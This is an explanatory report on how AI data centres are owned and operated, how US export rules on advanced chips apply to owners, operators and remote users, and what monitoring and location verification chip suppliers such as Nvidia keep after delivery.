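# Ownership, colocation and cloud models of AI data centres, and who controls the chips under each

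## The parts of an AI data centre and who can hold each

An AI data centre is an industrial site that supplies electricity, cooling and network connections to thousands of specialised chips, on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. One company may build and own all of it. Or one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent out computing time on them to customers elsewhere. Governments care about this division because the most capable chips come from a few American designers, chiefly Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export, mainly to limit what Chinese companies can obtain. Countries that want computing power on their own soil, such as the Gulf states and several in Southeast Asia, therefore usually buy chips over which a foreign government keeps a legal claim.

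The host country is the country where the data centre is located. The supplier is the company that designs and sells the chips, and the supplier's government is the state whose export law covers them, in practice mostly the United States. What each of the three can do once the chips have arrived depends a good deal on who holds which part of the data centre.

### From the ground up

An AI data centre first needs land and power. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, put a typical new data centre at about 20 megawatts and the largest campuses at more than 100, roughly the consumption of a city of 100,000 people. Power usually comes from the public grid at high voltage through a substation, with batteries and diesel generators as backup. The land and power infrastructure are fixed in place and can hold up the rest of the project. Yu (2026), in *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, points out that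 a project with full permission to buy chips may still wait years for its grid connection.

The machines sit in a building with its own cooling plant. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when Pilz and Heim wrote, gives off up to 700 watts of heat, and most data centres keep their halls between 18 and 27°C. The company that runs the building normally also runs its security, including fences, biometric scanners, cameras and round-the-clock guards. It decides who can physically reach the machines, and it can cut their power. Running the building does not alone let the company log in to the machines or see what they are computing.

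The chips sit in servers, the servers in racks, and fast network links join the racks into a cluster that can work on one task. Pilz and Heim estimate that 20 megawatts could support about 16,000 H100s. A server with eight of the chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts would run about 15,700 chips (20,000 ÷ 10.2 × 8) if all the power reached the servers. By Pilz and Heim's own figures only 70 to 90% does, which lowers the estimate to somewhere between 11,000 and 14,000. The building and its supporting equipment would cost $100–200 million, excluding the chips. Yu, who spent two decades underwriting long-lived assets such as aircraft, notes that the building and electrical plant may last for decades while the processors become obsolete much sooner. A site owner who wants to stay current must therefore buy new chips several times in the life of one building, and each time the supplier's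 government could block the sale.

Administrator rights let their holder open and close user accounts, install software, start and stop jobs, and read the logs that record them. The rights consist of passwords and cryptographic keys, so a company can exercise them from an office on another continent. The operator is the company that runs the computing equipment day to day and holds these rights, although the trade also uses the word for whoever runs the building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) counts as an operator any company that either runs a data centre's operations or provides cloud services. Its starting list includes Equinix, which Pilz and Heim rank as the largest data centre landlord. Running a building's power and cooling does not give a landlord administrator rights over its tenants' servers.

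A cloud service may run on top of the machines. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* repeats the standard definition of cloud computing as on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources, with little effort from the provider each time. Cloud services differ in how much of the software the customer runs. Some providers sell a finished application, such as web mail, and others sell a ready-made environment in which customers install their own programs. AI developers more often rent raw capacity, commonly as virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. With bare metal, the customer rents whole servers and controls the software on them, which gives the customer much of the administrator's power. Alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the OECD lists smaller companies such as CoreWeave and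 Nebius that sell only AI computing. The industry calls newer firms of this kind neoclouds, and they often keep their chips in rented space.

The last party is the end user, the company or person whose work runs on the chips. Pilz and Heim observe that cloud customers usually do not know where the machines are. A provider that sells through a reseller may also know only the reseller, not the end user.

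These parts can have different owners from different countries. Yu describes a campus of three data centres in Indonesia whose developer, DayOne, has its headquarters in Singapore. Two Singaporean banks, DBS and UOB, arranged 6.7 trillion rupiah ($378 million) of financing for it with the Indonesia Investment Authority. Yu does not identify the owner of the chips or the end users, and notes that the agreements covering these details are rarely public. If a Japanese fund owned the servers, an American neocloud ran them and a studio in Vietnam rented them to render films, five countries would have some stake in the same server room. Richardson and colleagues found that another country's government or companies were involved in about two-thirds of 775 data centre projects outside the United States.

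### Four arrangements

Most data centres combine the parts in one of a few ways. In greenfield ownership, one company builds a new data centre and owns the site and the chips. In a joint venture, two or more partners own a company together, sharing capital, control rights and returns. In colocation, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and a tenant brings chips that it owns or leases. In a cloud arrangement, customers rent computing and never hold the hardware. In a hybrid cloud, a provider splits its system between its own sites and a customer's or partner's site, and runs it as one service.

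| Arrangement | Site and building | Chips and servers | Administrator rights | Relationship with the end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield ownership | One company | The same company | Normally the same company | The same company, which may be its own end user |
| Joint venture | The joint company, or one partner | The joint company, or one partner | Whichever company the partners appoint | Set by the partners' agreement |
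| Colocation | Landlord | Tenant, or the firm it leases from | Tenant, or a contractor it hires | Tenant |
| Cloud and hybrid cloud | Provider or its landlord; in a hybrid, also the customer or partner | Usually the provider | Provider, shared with the customer on bare metal | Provider or a reseller |

The rows overlap because they describe different aspects of a data centre. Pilz and Heim classify data centres by whether the building's owner hosts its own hardware or someone else's, and by whether the hardware's owner uses it or rents it out. A cloud provider can therefore work from a building it owns or from colocated space, and a joint venture can rent its halls to tenants or start a cloud business. (They use "hybrid" for an owner that rents out its spare capacity, which is different from a hybrid cloud.) They estimate that 50 to 70% of all data centre hardware in 2023 was in buildings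 that the hardware's owner also owned, though they call their estimates uncertain. The figures cover all computing, not just AI, and the neoclouds have grown since.

Contracts settle what the table leaves open. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* reports that parties now attach tables to their agreements showing, for each category of regulation, which duties fall on one side, which they share and who must help whom. Two colocation deals that otherwise look identical can therefore differ in who screens customers or responds to regulators. However, many jurisdictions class data centres as critical infrastructure, and the law firm notes that the facility's operator cannot pass the resulting security obligations to its tenants.

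### What control consists of

Yu is right that "ownership is not control," but control of AI chips itself consists of three abilities. The first is governing access, which means deciding who may use the chips, how much and for how long, and shutting users out. The second is monitoring who is running work on the chips and what kind of work it is, using customer records, system logs or a rack's power draw. The third is enforcing export rules by stopping or penalising breaches, through measures such as fines, seizure or refusing to supply more chips.

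Different parties can hold different powers over an AI data centre. A landlord can switch off a whole hall but learns almost nothing about the work inside. A cloud provider can shut out one customer without affecting the others and can see much of what its customers do, but it cannot fine anybody. The supplier's government can impose penalties but cannot log in to the systems. For a country seeking independence, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats the central issue as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate them and act on them within local limits and policies. By that test, a state could own every chip in a building and still lack control if a foreign company's engineers monitored and ran the system.

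Monitoring and enforcement depend on each other. Yu argues that a government that cannot audit what runs inside a facility on its own territory cannot enforce any commitment it received. That is a little too strong, since a whistleblower or a customs record can also expose a breach, but a government that can audit can do so on a schedule rather than rely on luck.

Six questions bring out who holds these abilities in any given data centre:

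1. Who has legal title to the chips? The owner can sell them, move them or pledge them to a bank, subject to export law.
2. Who can physically reach them? This may be the landlord's guards and technicians, or the host country's police.
3. Who holds administrator rights, and from which country?
4. Who knows the end user? A name on an invoice is weaker knowledge than a check on who owns the customer and what it intends to do.
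5. Whose law binds each party? The landlord, the tenant, the operator and the end user may all have different answers.
6. Who can stop the service, and how selectively? Cutting the power stops everyone, while closing an account stops one customer.

The first four are largely matters of fact and contract. The fifth depends on how states divide authority among themselves. It also affects the sixth, because a company that can stop a service may be under a legal order to stop it or to keep it running.

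### Territory, nationality and the overlap between them

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over persons, things and events. States mostly accept that they need a recognised connection to a matter before they regulate it, and two kinds of connection matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state applies its law to whatever happens within its borders, so the host country has authority over a data centre. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. An American company operating servers in Malaysia is therefore subject to both Malaysian and American law. Richardson and colleagues call such companies "jurisdictional hooks", through which a government can reach computing in another country.

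Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* explains that international law sets no formal hierarchy among grounds for jurisdiction, which is why claims conflict. US export law expressly leaves companies to deal with these conflicts. Under *Part 734*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, complying with either US rules or foreign law does not excuse anyone from the other.

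The overlap is manageable because a state's power to make rules reaches further than its power to enforce them. A state may legislate for its companies' conduct abroad, but Ryngaert notes that it can generally enforce its laws only on its own territory. The host country can send officers into the data centre. The United States can fine the operator's head office, but it needs the host's cooperation, or at least its tolerance, for anything that requires physical access to the racks. BIS has authority to check chips abroad after delivery, though its own regulation commits its officials to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. Richardson and colleagues sensibly conclude that control depends on enforcement power, international agreements and the company's willingness to comply, as well as a claim of jurisdiction. Companies do not always promise to comply. According to A&O Shearman,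 Microsoft has committed to going to court if it is ever ordered to suspend its European cloud operations.

Nationality is also harder to establish for a company than for a person. A subsidiary that an American firm incorporates in the host country is formally a local company. US sanctions rules nevertheless extend to foreign firms under American control. This practice has drawn protests, including one from the European Community in 1982, but the United States has not withdrawn it. Some export rules likewise depend on a company's ultimate parent, the one at the top of the ownership chain. Since 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, this has applied to certain customers that use data centres remotely and have ultimate parents headquartered in China.

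States can also agree that a facility in one country will fall under another's jurisdiction. Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia have offered to host cloud facilities on these terms, known as "data embassies". US export law bases its reach on the origin of goods, which fits neither ground neatly. It covers US-origin items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made products of American technology. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (2023) notes that these foreign-made products may contain no American parts and never enter the United States, and argues that such rules are lawful only where the regulating state has a genuine link to what it regulates.

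### What an export licence is

Export law works mainly through licences. An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction that its rules would otherwise forbid. In the United States, BIS issues these licences, which can authorise exports from the country, re-exports from one foreign country to another, or other regulated activities. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that a company can use without applying if it meets the stated conditions. Many goods need neither, because American export law can cover an item without requiring a licence for a particular sale.

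BIS can attach conditions to a chip licence, and its authority continues after delivery. Yu's description of a licence as a yes-or-no decision on whether a given buyer may purchase given equipment therefore fits only the sale itself. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, and such a transfer can need its own licence. A data centre owner may therefore have to apply to BIS when the chips' use or user changes, even if the chips do not move.

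## How US export rules follow the chips, their owner and their remote users

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore orders a thousand Nvidia chips from a server maker in Taiwan for a data centre in Malaysia. US export law covers the chips even if they never enter the United States, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach for AI chips when it rewrote many other rules in November 2026. The delivery to Malaysia is a re-export. If the company later sells the chips to a Malaysian firm in the next building, that is an in-country transfer. If it keeps the chips but changes their end use, that can also count as an in-country transfer. In each case, whether a licence is needed depends on the chip's performance, the country, the company receiving or using the chip, and the purpose.

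If an engineer in Shanghai rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data crosses the border. BIS took the view in 2009 that selling this kind of service is not an export. Its later controls attach conditions to the chips, at first based on who owned them and now also on who uses them remotely.

### The cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to someone who asks how the rules apply to particular facts. BIS (2009) issued one about companies that rented out computing over the internet and could not see which programs their customers ran. BIS reasoned that such a provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The service therefore fell outside the export regulations, and the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

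However, a provider that sent its customers controlled software or non-public technical manuals was exporting them. American companies also needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the licence requirement just by not confirming how its service would be used.

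One of the 2009 answers anticipated the later rules by applying a condition on hardware to its remote users. It concerned computers exported from the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS confirmed that the condition still applied after a cloud provider acquired such a computer, although the cloud service itself was unregulated. But it did not apply the condition to clouds that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which one a given customer was using.

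BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. The customers used programs on a provider's server without downloading them, and BIS found no export of software, even when the customers were foreign governments.

This gap mattered much more once AI developers needed chips by the thousand. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US controls before November 2026 did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would need a licence. A Chinese developer that could not buy a thousand H100s could rent them in Malaysia. However, both opinions concerned the service, and neither guaranteed that a cloud provider could buy chips regardless of what it meant to do with them.

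### Controls on the owner

In November 2023 BIS introduced a licence requirement based on the buyer's headquarters, because a control based only on destination would have let a Chinese company take delivery through a subsidiary in a third country. The requirement covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS's example in the regulations is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad. From then on such a provider needed a licence to install its own advanced chips in Malaysia, but it could still rent such chips from a Malaysian owner.

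BIS also tried to make exports easier for data centres it trusted. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which offered advance approval to data centres in specified countries so that suppliers could ship to them without a separate licence each time. In *Advanced Compute Resources*, BIS says the owner of the chips should apply, and recognises that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the chips' digital security and use the computing.

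The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models. The rule would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and given some of them a quota of computing power. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the rule also split the validated programme into a universal version, for companies from the United States and certain allies, and a national one. Smaller buyers could have received chips with up to 26,900,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power, per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s.

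In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations. The announcement left it unclear whether BIS had also suspended the older requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A year later, BIS issued guidance saying it had not. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that, until further notice, "bona fide" data centre operators need not stop using or servicing their existing chips because of the guidance. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define the term.

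BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The status of the validated programme is less clear, but it has probably survived in some form because it came from a separate rule, three months older than the Diffusion Rule. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a site that republishes customs regulations, still carried the programme's conditions, including limits on where a validated data centre could store the weights of advanced models. Those conditions rely on an export category for model weights that the November rule abolished. A data centre owner would be wise to confirm the programme's status with BIS before relying on it.

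### Customer checks on chips sold to China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on direct sales of advanced AI chips to China and, in return, asked for much closer attention to remote users. It had previously presumed that it would refuse applications for such sales. BIS (2026) now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The conditions include a 50% cap on volume and testing of the shipments. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that an American laboratory with no stake in the deal must do the testing in the United States.

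The Chinese buyer must run know-your-customer checks to establish who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do. These checks must keep prohibited users off the chips even when the buyer is a cloud company renting out computing, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and five other places or whose ultimate parent is there. So by early 2026, a Chinese cloud company that bought H200s under licence had to screen its remote customers for the US government, while a Malaysian cloud company with the same chips could still rent them to a Chinese developer without seeking anyone's approval. The November rule removed much of that difference.

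### The November 2026 rule, clause by clause

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips in foreign data centres to train or run advanced models that could support military or intelligence work. As an interim final rule, it took effect when published on 19 November, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.

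The main clause requires a licence for the export, re-export or in-country transfer of advanced chips and servers if the party making the transaction has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to certain companies. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The clause does not declare remote access to be an export, and Wiley concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud services without wholly reversing it. In effect, BIS has returned to the method it recognised in 2009, which leaves the service unrestricted but attaches a condition about remote users to the hardware.

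These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Johnson (2026) misses this point in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, which describes a restriction on sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. A Singaporean subsidiary of a company headquartered in Hangzhou counts as a Chinese customer, but employing Chinese engineers does not make a Singaporean company one. A company with many Chinese shareholders and a head office in Singapore is harder to classify. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to examine direct and indirect ownership and control, but the licence test refers to headquarters. A separate BIS rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies used a 50% ownership test, but BIS (2025) suspended that rule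 until 9 November 2026.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS counts this at a single data centre or across "linked data centres", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by putting half of a Chinese customer's chips in Johor and half in Jakarta if one system manages both. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This may be expensive for large clouds because they are built to move work to whichever machines are free.

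The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later starts providing a Chinese company with computing above the threshold, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another party, must first obtain a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase. This is probably the clause that affects data centre companies most, because they must now monitor their customers for as long as they hold the chips.

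A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. US export law normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. This exemption, called *de minimis*, is not available here to anyone who knows of the prohibited use. A server assembled in Thailand with Thai power supplies and Taiwanese memory is therefore subject to the rule because it contains American chips, even if they make up little of its value.

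BIS exempts one type of work from the licence requirement, "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can train a recommender one month and a language model the next. To find out which a customer is training, a provider that rents out bare metal would have to rely on the customer's word or on indirect evidence.

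A data centre that was already providing more than the threshold to Chinese customers before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or it will "face future export restrictions". If the chips and the customer stay the same, there may be no new export or transfer to license, which may explain why this unusually worded penalty is the loss of future chips rather than a fine for past ones. That loss would still be serious for a company that has to replace its processors every few years.

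### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

BIS refers to the technical notes in its list of controlled goods for the definition of TPP. The formula there is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers that it multiplies. Chip makers' data sheets already count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. In practice one can therefore take the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply it by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Advertised speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and usually doubles the headline figure, do not.

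The server version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives 4,800 as the level at which BIS controls a data centre chip, or 1,600 if the chip's performance density is high enough. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre could provide Chinese customers with 757 H100s without exceeding it, but not 758.

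In Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, the B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 and a limit of 333 chips. The faster Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks perform 5,000 trillion, for a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them reach the 12,000,000 limit exactly. Each rack holds 72 chips, so a customer could use at most four whole racks. Blackwell Ultra, a later version, is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic. It performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000 and lowers the limit to 200 chips.

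These numbers are small for the industry. Servers holding 758 H100s draw just under one megawatt. Chinese customers could use about 5 to 7% of the chips in a typical new 20-megawatt data centre before the owner needed a licence. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import in one year.

TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year therefore stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week appears to exceed it, although the first gets about 45 times as much computing. The rule is also unclear about whether to add separate customers together, because BIS refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If three unrelated Chinese firms rent 300 H100s each, the operator is far below the limit if they are counted separately, but over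 it, at 14.2 million TPP, if they are added together. The word "aggregate" favours adding them together, and a cautious operator would do so.

### Who has to know what

The knowledge test applies to whoever makes the transaction. At the sale, this is the exporter or re-exporter, often the supplier or a server maker. After delivery, it is usually the chips' owner or the operator. The following table shows how the rule applies to the main data-centre arrangements.

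| Arrangement | Before the sale, the exporter needs to know | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield ownership | The buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and whether it will serve outside customers | The owner must notice if it begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold |
| Joint venture | The joint company's ultimate parent and the partners' plans for the computing | The joint company needs its partners' customer records if they sell the computing separately |
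| Colocation | The tenant's customers, as well as the tenant's own ownership | The tenant must track its customers; the landlord normally transfers no chips |
| Cloud | The provider's likely customers and how much computing they will use | The provider must know each large customer's ultimate parent and add up what Chinese customers use |
| Hybrid cloud | The same, for both the provider and the partner that hosts part of the system | Provider and partner must combine their figures if the sites count as linked |

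The threshold is hardest to apply to colocation, because BIS measures it by data centre and a building may house several tenants. If two tenants each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers, the building exceeds the limit although neither tenant does. The landlord knows both tenants but has no access to their customer lists. BIS would have to specify in its definition of a data centre whether it counts the building or each tenant's system, and the comment period is a good time to raise this.

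The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a cloud provider cannot check only a Singaporean reseller if it has reason to think that the computing will go to a company in Beijing. In 2009 BIS told providers that they did not need to ask about nationality. A provider with advanced chips now has to find out who owns its customers' parent companies, and its contracts with resellers will have to give it the right to ask.

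### New licences for five countries

The November rule also restricts exports by destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster report that BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for three country groups. These groups have long included the Gulf states, although BIS announced an easing of controls for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026.

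The licence requirement does not apply when the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The exporter must file a report to use this exclusion. If a Malaysian company and an American one ordered the same servers for neighbouring halls in Johor, only the Malaysian company would have to wait for a licence from BIS. In colocation, the exclusion depends on the tenant that receives and uses the chips, so a Malaysian landlord can avoid the licence requirement by letting its halls to an American company. The rule favours arrangements in which local firms own the land and building and American firms own the chips.

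The exclusion for American owners covers only the country licence, so an American cloud company still needs a licence under the remote access control to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP from Johor to a Chinese customer.

The rule also puts pressure on host governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. It may also add the foreign companies involved to the Entity List, the US list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A host country that does not check its data centres could therefore lose access to chips for all its companies, including those that follow the rules.

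### Disputes over the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Lawyers have been more critical, particularly of BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese remote users, which Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable".

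The disagreement may depend on what the word "for" means. Since 2023 BIS has required a licence for chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian cloud company bought 5,000 chips because a Chinese developer had agreed to rent all of them, one could argue that the chips were for the developer and that the sale had needed a licence all along. The cloud company could reply that it owned the chips and sold a service, and that BIS had twice said in writing that such services were not exports. At least for ordinary rentals, the cloud company seems to have the better argument, because BIS would hardly have needed a new rule if the older one had already covered them. Its argument is weaker if the Chinese customer chose the hardware and rented all of it for most of its useful life.

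The rule is also unusual because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS (2026) announced. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS officials will have to interpret and enforce a text they did not draft, though its authorship does not affect its legal force.

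Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity for this. The doubt is reasonable, because BIS can compare shipments with licences, but to detect a breach of the remote access control it would have to notice one customer using about a megawatt of computing in a foreign building that may have a hundred megawatts. It will have to rely heavily on data centre companies' own records. It will also have to process licence applications for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, which have large data centre industries. The threat to withhold future chips is easier to carry out, because it requires no inspection abroad.

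China has threatened countermeasures. If it penalised companies for turning away Chinese customers, a cloud company with business in both countries might have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and US export law would not excuse it.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it still needed the Senate's approval. The November rule does not depend on the bill. It works through the export and transfer of hardware, so it does not cover chips that never leave the United States. When a Chinese company rents H100s in Virginia, no chips are exported, and the 2009 opinion still appears to protect the provider.

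## What a chip supplier can see and do after delivery

A chip supplier has the most power over a data centre before the chips arrive, when it can refuse a buyer for almost any commercial reason without asking a court or a government. Once the chips are installed, the owner holds the hardware and the operator holds the administrator rights, so the supplier needs help from at least one of them to learn much about what is happening in the data centre.

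### Choosing customers before delivery

Demand for Nvidia's AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), exceeds supply, so the company has a large say in which cloud firms can grow. It has begun to use that position to find out who will use the chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the technology news outlet The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if their intended data centre falls behind schedule. The company has not published these terms.

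Since November 2026, providers in Southeast Asia have had to register with Nvidia's monitoring software to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg.

Nvidia can also halt shipments to a whole region. A week after the November export rule took effect, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had instructions to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A Malaysian company that needs an export licence can apply to BIS, but it has no comparable procedure for challenging a supplier's decision to pause shipments.

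### What the supplier keeps after delivery

| Means | What it can reveal | What it can stop | Does it work without the owner's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and firmware | Little, unless they report back to the supplier | Security fixes and new features | The supplier can withhold updates, but the operator decides whether to install them |
| Warranty and spare parts | The serial number and condition of a returned part | Repairs and replacements | The supplier can refuse a claim, but learns nothing unless the owner makes one |
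| Support staff | Whatever logs and equipment the operator shows them | Help with faults | The supplier can withdraw its staff, but needs permission to send them in |
| Fleet-monitoring software | The chips' identity, condition and rough location | Nothing directly | No, the operator must install it |
| Contract terms | Any records or site visits that the buyer agreed to | Future sales, if the buyer breaks the terms | The buyer consents when it signs |

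The supplier can generally withhold things on its own, but it needs cooperation to see anything. Withholding takes effect slowly. If Nvidia stopped issuing a customer new versions of its drivers (the programs through which a server's operating system uses a chip) and firmware (the software stored on the device itself), the installed versions would keep working. The customer would suffer later, as security holes went unrepaired and new AI software began to require newer drivers.

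Refusing spare parts would take even longer to have much effect. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips and no source of replacements would lose about 45 in the first year and about 220 over five years. Power supplies and network equipment also break, so the real damage would be greater, but it would probably still matter less than being unable to buy the next generation of chips.

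Contract terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, and many owners never deal with Nvidia directly. The chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the owner. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable under US export law for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. They must ask questions if there are warning signs, but a supplier that sells through three intermediaries will know less than one that sells directly to the owner.

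### Nvidia's monitoring software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced the monitoring service that it now calls Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use, errors and how busy each chip is to a portal that Nvidia runs, and the customer views them on a dashboard. Nvidia said that the service was optional and could not change how the chips work. The readings it listed include no customer names, so Nvidia could learn from them that a chip in Johor had run at full capacity for a month, but not who had used it.

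By May 2026 the service was generally available and included attestation, a cryptographic check on a chip's identity and software. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the service can monitor three generations of chips, but attestation works only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the oldest, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, Nvidia therefore has weaker evidence that a reading comes from the chip it is supposed to describe.

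On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service covered more than 100,000 data centre chips at the time, roughly enough to fill seven to nine 20-megawatt data centres if all the chips were H100s. The announcement did not extend the requirement to American clouds operating abroad or to companies that build data centres for their own use.

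The operator still has to install the software, but a neocloud that refuses now risks its supply of chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. Most firms in his position would presumably do the same.

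Nvidia also visits customers' sites after shipment. A visit can confirm that the machines are where they should be that day, even if they are switched off and software alone cannot locate them.

### How location verification works

Location verification estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version that relies on landmark servers, which are computers at known locations. The steps are:

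1. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that no other chip has. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns it.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which establishes which chip answered.
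5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds

maximum distance = 200 km × *t* ÷ 2.

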